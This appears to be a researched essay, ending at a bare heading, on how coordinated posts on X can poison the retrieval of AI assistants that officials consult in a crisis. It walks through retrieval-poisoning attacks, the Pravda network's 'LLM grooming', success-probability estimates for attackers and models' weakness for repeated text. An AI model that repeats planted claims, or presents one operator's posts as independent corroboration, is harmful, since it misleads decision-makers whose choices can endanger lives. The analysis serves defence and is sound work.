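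The first test shows that planted content can get in, but not that it would displace good reporting, because an invented concept has no genuine articles to compete with. In tests on other subjects, the choice of platform mattered a great deal. A single article on a platform a service already favoured had more effect than over 20 matched posts elsewhere, and a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week even after 40 posts.

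### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to do this on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at AI models rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

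In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to NewsGuard's account in the AI Incident Database, the audit used 15 false narratives that the network had spread. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, later said that the chatbots repeated these narratives in about a third of their answers.

A study the following month found a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each question four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers, about 1 per cent, used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

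Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing the full set, and for counting a chatbot as repeating a claim even when it flagged the claim as disinformation. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap, but can't easily explain all of it. Five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and these produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if those 160 included all 21 answers that supported a false claim, the rate among them would be only 13 per cent. The rest of the difference must come from factors such as scoring, the choice of chatbots, or which of NewsGuard's questions they reused.

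The lower figure is also less precise than one based on 416 independent answers would be. Alyukov and colleagues collected all the answers on one day, and a chatbot mostly gives the same answer when asked the same question again. They used only 13 questions, so one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the result.

The researchers attribute the remaining failures to data voids. NewsGuard's narrow questions produced 14 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, and the other 20 came from equally specific questions that the researchers had written to match Pravda stories. Questions about broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked produced none. Most of the 34 answers included some caution, but about a third of those that did not support the claim presented Pravda sites as part of "conflicting reports". An official could easily conclude from this that the matter was in real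 doubt.

Other researchers see more deliberate manipulation. Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to accidental exposure to widely copied falsehoods and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research finding that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots. Riddle Russia reads that investigation's results as support for the data-void explanation, but also reports that questions about NATO and peace talks produced more pro-Kremlin links than questions about Ukrainian refugees. The press has covered NATO and the peace talks extensively, so a shortage of articles can't fully explain the results, although particular questions about these topics may have few good answers.

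The two explanations are compatible, because a void makes the retrieval condition easy to meet and an attacker can look for or create one. The average user rarely asks about such subjects, so the 5 per cent figure is reassuring for the public. But an official who asks whether a particular garrison mutinied within the last hour is asking the kind of narrow, poorly covered question that produced the Pravda citations.

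### From a stored collection to a live feed

The chance that an attack on the official's assistant succeeds is roughly the product of three probabilities,

success = g × r × a,

where g is the chance that the official asks a question the planted posts match, r is the chance that enough of those posts then reach the prompt, and a is the chance that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading them. PoisonedRAG sets g at 1, because the attacker knows the question. Chen and colleagues also set r at 1, because they place the pages in the results. Neither study's rate can therefore be applied directly to X.

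The attacker has to guess the question, which makes g less than 1. But the rewording test showed that the guess need not be exact, and a crisis narrows the range of questions officials are likely to ask. An attacker can also start a rumour and wait for people to look it up. Guerra and colleagues call this priming, and assume in their tests that it has already worked.

A post also soon sinks below newer ones, whereas a false passage in an archive can remain there for years until someone asks a relevant question. This makes it harder to prepare for a question that may never come, but it matters little to a government that knows when a crisis will start. An attacker using a live feed also doesn't have to wait for a web search to find new pages. Liu and colleagues usually waited between a day and more than five days for their first citation, by which time the official would have decided whether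 to move staff out of the port city.

Competition from genuine posts is the attacker's biggest problem. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of the Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so planted texts faced little competition. A feed with only four genuine posts, as in the first hour of the mutiny, would closely resemble those experimental conditions. As an invented example, suppose that g is 0.9, a is 0.3, and r falls from 0.9 in the first hour to 0.2 by morning. The attacker's chance of success would fall from about 24 per cent to about 5 per cent, so the same model could be unsafe at two in the morning and fairly safe by breakfast.

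The retrievers in PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG rank passages by their text alone. If X's search also counts likes and reposts, that would hinder a lone attacker more than a network of accounts that can like one another's posts.

Although the attacker faces these obstacles, adding texts to a collection drawn from X takes only an account, whereas adding them to a ministry's archive of cables would take an insider or a break-in. The persuasive part of a PoisonedRAG text is also short enough to fit in an ordinary post.

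A web assistant can also give a ministry's website more weight than a new blog. Liu and colleagues could not get their self-hosted blog cited, which suggests that the choice of site matters. When every document comes from X, the system has to judge accounts instead of websites. The available signals include followers, account age and paid checkmarks, which the operators of wartime networks have already shown they can acquire.

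## Why many agreeing posts may be one piece of evidence

Suppose the official opens the ten links under the assistant's answer and finds posts from ten different accounts, all saying that the garrison has mutinied. How much this should raise the official's confidence depends on why the posts agree. If ten residents each looked at the barracks, their agreement is very strong evidence, but if nine of them only repeated the tenth's post, the ten posts are hardly stronger evidence than one.

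### From ten posts to a probability

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to revise a probability:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Mutinies are rare, so suppose the official starts by giving this one a probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each of the ten accounts would report a mutiny with probability 0.6 if it had happened and 0.2 if it had not. Each post then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, so one post raises the probability to 2.9 per cent.

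The accounts are independent if, given whether the mutiny happened, what one posts does not depend on what the others post. In that case their ratios multiply. Ten ratios of 3 multiply to 59,049, and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. But if nine accounts copied the tenth, and would have copied it whatever it said, their posts add no evidence. The ratio for all ten is still 3, and the probability is 2.9 per cent.

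A hostile government could make the posts even weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one operator controls all ten accounts and would have made them report a mutiny whether or not one happened. The chance of seeing ten reports is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.016, if the mutiny happened, and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.010, if it did not. The ratio is about 1.6, so the ten reports raise the probability of a mutiny only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

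This may look wrong, since there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody is running a campaign. But independent accounts are seldom unanimous. Even if the mutiny is real, all ten would report it only about 6 times in 1,000, whereas a campaign would produce ten reports every time. The campaign is therefore a likelier explanation of the unanimity than ten honest witnesses are, and each further post makes it likelier:

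| Accounts, all reporting a mutiny | Probability of a mutiny if they are independent | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of a campaign | Probability of a mutiny with that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 21% | 12.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 71% | 8.4 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 1.004 | 1.0% |

With a 5 per cent threshold for moving staff out of the city, three unanimous posts would justify the move and ten would not.

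*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in police line-ups. They estimated from experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They then allowed a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95 per cent certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. This result fits a rule in ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, voted to convict.

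### What the result depends on

The figure of 1.6 per cent is sensitive to the assumptions. Genuine witnesses hear the same shots and read one another's posts, so all ten would report a real mutiny more often than 6 times in 1,000. That raises the ratio, but it can't exceed 100, because the probability of the ten reports is at most 100 per cent if the mutiny happened and, given the possible campaign, at least 1 per cent if it didn't. A ratio of 100 would raise the official's estimate of the probability of a mutiny from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. To be more confident than that, the official would need evidence that the operator could not have produced, or a good reason to think that nobody was running a campaign.

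The calculation also assumes that a campaign is equally likely with or without a mutiny, but a government may have less need to invent a mutiny when a real one is under way. If the chance of a campaign were 1 per cent without a mutiny and 0.5 per cent with one, twenty unanimous posts would roughly halve the odds of a mutiny.

Accounts that don't report a mutiny are evidence too. Suppose seven of the ten report one and three post about something else. An operator who would have used all ten accounts can't be responsible, so the ratio is 3⁷ × 0.5³, or about 273, and the probability is 73 per cent. So seven reports out of ten are much more convincing than ten out of ten, at least until operators learn not to use every account. But an official using an assistant can't make this comparison, because the retriever leaves out the three accounts that posted about something else.

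The way the retriever selects posts also undermines the figure of 59,049. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if somebody chose the ten accounts before knowing what they would post, but a retriever chooses them because their posts match the question. Suppose 100 independent accounts could have reported a mutiny. If there is no mutiny, about 20 of them will report one anyway, and there is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least ten will. The retriever will therefore almost certainly find ten reports whether or not there is a mutiny, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of about 1.002, even if nobody copied anyone or ran a campaign. The official would learn much more from the total number of reports, which would be about 60 with a mutiny and about 20 without.

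### When varied sources confirm less

A second source is not always better than a second report from the first. The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, evidence confirms a claim more strongly when it comes from more varied sources, but Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis has exceptions.

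In their model a source is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a random device that gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. Two matching reports from different sources confirm a claim more than two from the same source only if

(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1/2.

Suppose that a resident's account has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable account would report a mutiny only 10 per cent of the time. The left side of the condition is 0.72, so it fails. If the reports are about the mutiny itself, two reports from one account have a likelihood ratio of 26, while one report from each of two accounts gives about 12. An unreliable account, which reports at random, would seldom report a mutiny twice, so the repetition suggests that the account is reliable. In this example, that increases the likelihood ratio more than having two independent accounts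 does.

A second report from the same account can also lower confidence if it concerns something new. An account of doubtful reliability might report gunfire at the barracks and then the arrest of the commander. If unreliable accounts tend to report everything, and neither event is very likely even in a mutiny, the second report is mainly evidence that the account is unreliable.

Coordinated accounts, however, are biased instead of random, because their operator wants them to report a mutiny. So a is close to 1, the left side of the condition is close to 0, and separate sources are better. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) likewise found that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are biased instead of random, though not for every degree of independence. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, which Claveau later wrote with Grenier, reports further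 exceptions and finds that the thesis can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) allows for both honest mistakes by reliable sources and bias in unreliable ones. The thesis then fails in fewer cases, and it holds in most realistic ones, where biased sources are very biased. A government's paid accounts are surely very biased, so the official has good reason to look for independent sources.

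Sources that have read one another can be more informative than independent ones if they disagree. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives an example with two experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time when working alone, starting from even odds of sabotage. The example assumes that reading a correct report halves an expert's error rate and reading a wrong one doubles it. If both experts report sabotage, its probability is 94 per cent if they worked separately and 90 per cent if one had read the other's report. If one expert reads the other's report of no sabotage and still reports sabotage, the probability is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when two independent experts disagree. In the port city, a resident who has seen the rumour and still posts that the barracks are quiet may deserve more weight than one who never heard it.

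No one can yet do this arithmetic properly for a real feed. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that talk to each other and sources with similar backgrounds. All three can produce the same agreement but call for different corrections. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks in their current form can't represent even a small social network, in which people both influence others and are influenced by them. The table above illustrates how much independence matters, but an assistant could not reliably compute such figures from ten posts.

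### Whether people discount a shared origin

An official might still roughly allow for copying. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people do this. They gave 240 Americans invented news articles about Japan's economy. Two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles each cited a different expert in one group and all cited the same expert in the other. A comparison group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

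On a 100-point scale, readers who saw four experts were 15 points more confident in the economy than the comparison group. Readers who saw one expert four times were 13 points more confident, and the 2-point difference could easily be chance. Readers were good at recognising which experts the articles had cited, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The result also held when student essays, whose writers could not have checked the claims, replaced the articles. It held even when participants had just said that independent agreement was more believable.

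Yousif and colleagues found that people do discount repetition when a claim is about something a person can see directly, such as an event. A report of a mutiny is this kind of claim, but readers can discount repeated reports only if they know that the reports all go back to one witness. A summary saying "multiple accounts report a mutiny" leaves that information out.

People may also become more sceptical as the copies accumulate. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed 132 people mock X posts in which experts supported genetically modified crops. After four supporting posts, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. By the tenth, confidence had levelled off among people who kept seeing the same expert but was still rising among those who saw new ones. A second experiment with negative claims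 gave a similar result.

Other results are less encouraging. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims from mock social media posts, and most were insensitive to whether the posts shared sources. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, by Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, people investigated a warehouse fire. Most preferred to hear from a second investigator who had not read the first one's report. Yet agreement from that investigator did not change their minds more than agreement from one who had read it. This may be partly because everyone saw both reports and had to imagine having seen only one. Trained analysts might do better than these volunteers, but people can evidently know that independence matters and still fail to allow for it.

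### Whether models discount it

An assistant could trace the posts to their origins before answering, but research on how models weigh conflicting texts gives little reason to assume it will. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that models relied too heavily on a text's relevance to the question. Many stylistic changes that influence human readers had no effect on the models or made a text less convincing to them. The paper examined what texts contained, not who wrote them.

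In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the attribution changed each model's answer. Models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. All 13 also favoured social media users with more followers, and an operator can buy followers.

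Repetition overturned this ranking: when two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, every model favoured their version over the government's. The second copy moved the models' answers by 34 percentage points on average. Two copies from one user moved them by 30 points. Listing both users above a single copy moved them by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

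An instruction to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better and, combined with an instruction about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition on one small model by up to 79 per cent. Deleting duplicates would have been simpler in this experiment, but it is much harder when twenty accounts make the same claim in different words.

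These models had at most 72 billion parameters and had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so today's leading assistants may do better. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, repetition hardly affected Gemini 3 Flash but apparent variety did, so such a system can still treat one operator using three names as three sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often treated the posts as possibly coordinated, so a model can allow for coordination.

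### When an answer returns as a source

Copying can also pass through the assistant. In circular reporting, one claim returns by several routes and looks like corroboration. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, intelligence agencies circulated many reports that came from a single defector, code-named Curveball.

An assistant that answers in public makes such a loop easy to start. Suppose one resident posts that the garrison has mutinied. Somebody asks Grok on X whether this is true, and Grok replies that a post reports a mutiny. A third user posts a screenshot of the reply, and a small news site posts a link to its article saying that reports of a mutiny are spreading. The official's assistant now finds four posts. All four depend on the resident, so together they should raise the probability only to 2.9 per cent. If the assistant treated them as independent, with a ratio of 3 each,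 it would raise the probability to 45 per cent. If the resident then deletes the original post as a mistake, the other three remain, and nobody can see that they had one origin.

There are no public figures on how often Grok's search returns Grok's own replies, but Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, has cited them. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles, 883,858 in total, in the three days after its launch. They found 1,050 citations of conversations with Grok that users had shared on X, and another 232 of posts by Grok's own account. In one shared conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok supplied a list that it described as partly solid and partly speculative. One claim from the list then appeared in the opening section of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article,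 with the conversation cited as its source.

Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis", because a model's text becomes a source for an encyclopedia written by the same model or a closely related one. It was rare, making up about 1 in 35,000 of Grokipedia's roughly 45 million citations by their figures, and xAI may have changed its practice since. But the loop does the most harm on subjects with few other sources, which an average doesn't show. A mutiny in its first hour may have only four other sources to outweigh one recycled answer, while a well-documented subject has many.

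An AI-written reply can add evidence. If Grok had checked the resident's post against satellite images or a local official's statement, its reply would contain new information. The official reading the reply needs to know whether Grok made such a check, but may not be able to tell from the wording.

### The Double-Cross system

False agreement can arise in these loops without anyone intending it, but Britain created it deliberately in the Second World War. MI5, the domestic security service, captured or recruited almost all of Germany's agents in Britain and used many of them to send false reports. The Twenty Committee, chaired by the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, coordinated what they sent.

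MI5's Double Cross System had its greatest success in 1944, when the Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion near Calais instead of in Normandy. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, had persuaded German intelligence that he ran a network of 27 informants across Britain. He and his MI5 case officer had invented them all, and used them to report troops gathering in south-east England, opposite Calais. Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer code-named Brutus, reported on the same imaginary army group as though he worked at its headquarters. To the Germans, these looked like separate observers in different places with different kinds of access, but the British controlled them all.

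The agents each supplied different fragments, many of them true, and left German analysts to assemble the conclusion. A test for suspicious unanimity would therefore have been much less likely to catch them than to catch ten accounts that all post "mutiny". Garbo gained credibility by sending a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days after the landings, he reported that they were a diversion. Germany kept large forces near Calais for weeks. Historians differ over how much the agents contributed to this, since German commanders already had reasons to expect an attack there.

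Central control also made the system vulnerable. If German intelligence had discovered that one agent was working for the British, it would have had reason to doubt everyone connected with that agent, so MI5 tried to limit the links between agents. German analysts had few ways to discover the deception. By 1944 their aircraft could rarely photograph southern England, and much of the radio traffic that seemed to confirm the imaginary army came from British and American deception units.

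## How an answer becomes a decision

The night-duty official who asks about the garrison rarely decides what to do about it. The official writes a note, a colleague shortens it for a morning summary, and a minister reads the summary. Each works from the previous text instead of the posts.

Suppose one of the ten posts comes from a resident who lives opposite the barracks, and the other nine repeat it. The claim might change like this on its way to the minister:

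| Text | Wording | What the reader can still see |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's post | "I think the garrison has mutinied, but it's dark and I can only see the gate" | Who is speaking, from where, and how sure they are |
| The assistant's answer | "Multiple accounts on X report a mutiny at the garrison" | The platform, and the posts if the reader opens the links |
| The duty official's note | "Social media reporting indicates a mutiny at the garrison" | That the source was social media |
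| The morning summary | "The garrison has mutinied" | Nothing about the source |

The resident's doubt disappeared at the first step, and the name of the platform disappeared at the second. Nobody lied, and each version fairly summarizes the one before, but the claim has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and what people have done to it since.

This changes how much a sensible reader will believe. On the figures used earlier, ten posts that go back to one witness support a probability of only about 3 per cent, but a minister who has found the morning summary right nineteen times in twenty might reasonably put the probability of a mutiny at 95 per cent. If the resident then deletes the post as a mistake, the duty official could find out by trying the link again, but the minister's office has no link.

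### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026).

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of the episode. Four people familiar with it told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with AI help, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false"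 and said it "almost started a war".

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an analyst who used AI twice. The analyst first questioned a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then had AI turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the intelligence about the manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial or government-built, but a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different.

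None of these accounts mentions X, and the chatbot had at least two kinds of source, so the incident is evidence of lost provenance but not of dependence on one feed. It also shows that a second source doesn't help unless somebody compares it with the first. The classified material may even have made the conclusion more persuasive, since readers could not see which source supported which part.

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Military readers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and the software produced that format without the usual checking. Officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only when they examined the report closely. Either the report did not disclose that role or its readers missed the disclosure, although US intelligence agencies have long had rules on describing sources. Schuler also notes CNN's finding that the military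 and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

Officials did catch the mistake, which counts in favour of the existing procedures, but only after aircraft had taken off. Somebody checked again because the stakes were high. If the error had merely put the ship on a watch list, it might have gone unnoticed for months.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, so outsiders can't judge whether the chatbot made an absurd mistake or one that a tired analyst might have made alone. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. All the later accounts repeat CNN's, so they don't confirm it. Readers also can't tell whether the four anonymous sources had separate knowledge. In October, House Judiciary Democrats retold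 the episode as established fact in their letter to President Trump, with CNN's "sources say" only in a footnote.

Doubts can also get lost without a chatbot. In late February 2026 an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two main failures: the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and its computer systems did not exchange information. House Judiciary Democrats cite reporting that partly blames overreliance on AI, while the former officials and others interviewed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. Under either explanation, the analyst had written down the crucial doubt, but it did not reach the people who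 needed it.

### The Oval Office conversation

In December 2025 President Trump spent hours in the Oval Office with Elon Musk asking Grok questions, according to an anonymous official who was present. TIME magazine published the account on 1 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly called Maduro a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and said many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and celebrations followed. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". TIME's article included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the conversation.

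It is not known whether Grok searched X before answering. It may not have needed to, because Maduro's unpopularity was well documented, and tallies the opposition published after the 2024 election showed him losing by about two to one. If Grok did search, it would have found posts from a country where the government had suspended X, and even without a suspension, posts can't show what share of a population holds an opinion.

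It is also not known whether the answer affected the decision. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when the conversation took place, so the answer may only have encouraged a president who had largely decided. Some later coverage implies that it had more influence. The Euronews headline *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) raises the possibility, and a TechCrunch headline cited by House Judiciary Democrats states that Grok "reportedly encouraged" the capture. The official had described only a question about public reaction and its answer. A reader who saw only the headlines would be in much the same position as the minister with the morning summary.

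Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked Trump in a letter whether the reports were true, so the letter doesn't confirm TIME's account. They also requested a briefing by 11 November, as Wilkinson reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026), and argued that the law requires the White House to keep the prompts and answers. A full record of the conversation, including any searches, would show whether Grok had consulted X. The representatives also raised Musk's business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. But an answer predicting that Venezuelans would welcome Maduro's fall doesn't obviously serve those interests, so it isn't evidence that Musk influenced the answer.

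The celebrations are weak evidence that Grok is a good adviser. House Judiciary Democrats mention celebrations by exiles in the United States, whose reaction was easy to predict and may differ from that of people still in Venezuela. The prediction was hard to get wrong, because in a country of about 28 million people, "many" would be true if one in twenty celebrated. Suppose an excellent forecaster would get such a question right 95 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 85 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a correct answer is then about 1.1, so someone who thought Grok equally likely to be either should raise the probability that it is excellent from 50 to 53 per cent. A decision to capture a head of state also depends on harder questions, such as whether the army will fight and who will govern afterwards.

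### How readily people accept a machine's advice

A success like this can make people trust the next answer too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

People have died both when operators accepted a wrong automated answer and when they rejected a correct one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for threats, killing three people. The automated identification had failed, and the crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,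 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, so the result for the most knowledgeable probably rests on a small group.

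In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The percentages show how often each group changed its answer after receiving advice:

| Group | From an AI | From a human | Described as extensively tested | Described as still in testing |
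|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Public | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Overall, the cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time and the public 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public. Neither group responded significantly more to an AI than to a human. The cadets, unlike the public, responded nearly twice as much to advice from a source described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military training may be the reason, but say they can't prove it.

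Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The advice was correct in only half of the experimental conditions, so following it would make a cadet less accurate but barely affect the accuracy of someone who was guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, by which time chatbots had become common.

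The cadets are sensible to consider testing if the system was tested as described and the tests measured the right quality. The Pentagon's security review of Grok for Government, for example, did not measure accuracy.

These rates probably understate how much the duty official in the port city case would rely on an assistant. Each participant had already looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer, so accepting bad advice meant abandoning their own judgement. But the official can't see the barracks and has no earlier answer to abandon.

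Reliability can encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an assistant gives one wrong answer in a hundred, and an official has learned to check only one answer in twenty. About one wrong answer in every hundred answers gets through. If planted posts then make the assistant wrong a quarter of the time during a crisis, about 24 in a hundred get through. An official who still checked half the answers would let through about 12.

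### When the help is real, and whether readers open the links

AI advice can improve judgement. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast real events (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Those with an assistant built on a leading model were roughly a quarter more accurate than those given a weaker model that offered no forecasts. This held even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. An official with no assistant may simply guess, so it is fairer to compare AI advice with what officials would otherwise have done than with perfect analysis.

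Chenglei Si and colleagues found a similar benefit for fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which 80 crowdworkers judged factual claims with the help of either a model's explanation or passages from a search. The explanations were quicker to use and about as good overall, but people relied on them too much when they were wrong. Showing the passages alongside the explanation worked no better than showing the passages alone. This gives reason to doubt that links under an answer will protect the official, because these participants could see the source text without clicking.

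Most people don't click the links in an AI summary. Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on only 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when no summary appeared. That difference may partly be because Google shows summaries for questions that need little further reading. Officials with staff in danger would surely check sources more often than people looking up a recipe, but nobody has published comparable figures for officials.

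## How intelligence services grade a source and a claim

Intelligence officers also have to work from reports by people they can't fully trust about events they can't see. Many of them attach two grades to a report before passing it on, a letter for the source and a number for the claim. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed this system, known as the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it:

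| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A claim that is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source is a B2.

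The letter grade for a source depends mainly on its record. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who criticises the system in *From Unreliable Sources*, describes a NATO standard from 2003 under which an A source is "tried and trusted", an E source has proved unworthy of confidence, and an F source has not been used before. The number grade for a claim depends on what else the service knows. To give a 1, the grader must be certain that the matching information came from a different source. Without that certainty, the claim can still get a 2 if the quantity and quality of earlier reports make it likely enough. Grades 3 to 5 depend on how well the claim fits earlier reporting.

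Officers are supposed to grade the source and the claim separately because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. If a trusted military attaché passes on a taxi driver's rumour, the attaché is still trusted, but the rumour may deserve a 4. If a known liar says the barracks gate is shut and a satellite image shows it shut, the report is an E1. A single combined grade would hide the reason for believing each report.

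F and 6 mean that nobody has enough information to judge the source or the claim, so they are not the worst grades even though they come last in the table. An E source has given people reason to distrust it, while an F account may belong to the best-placed witness in the port city.

### Curveball

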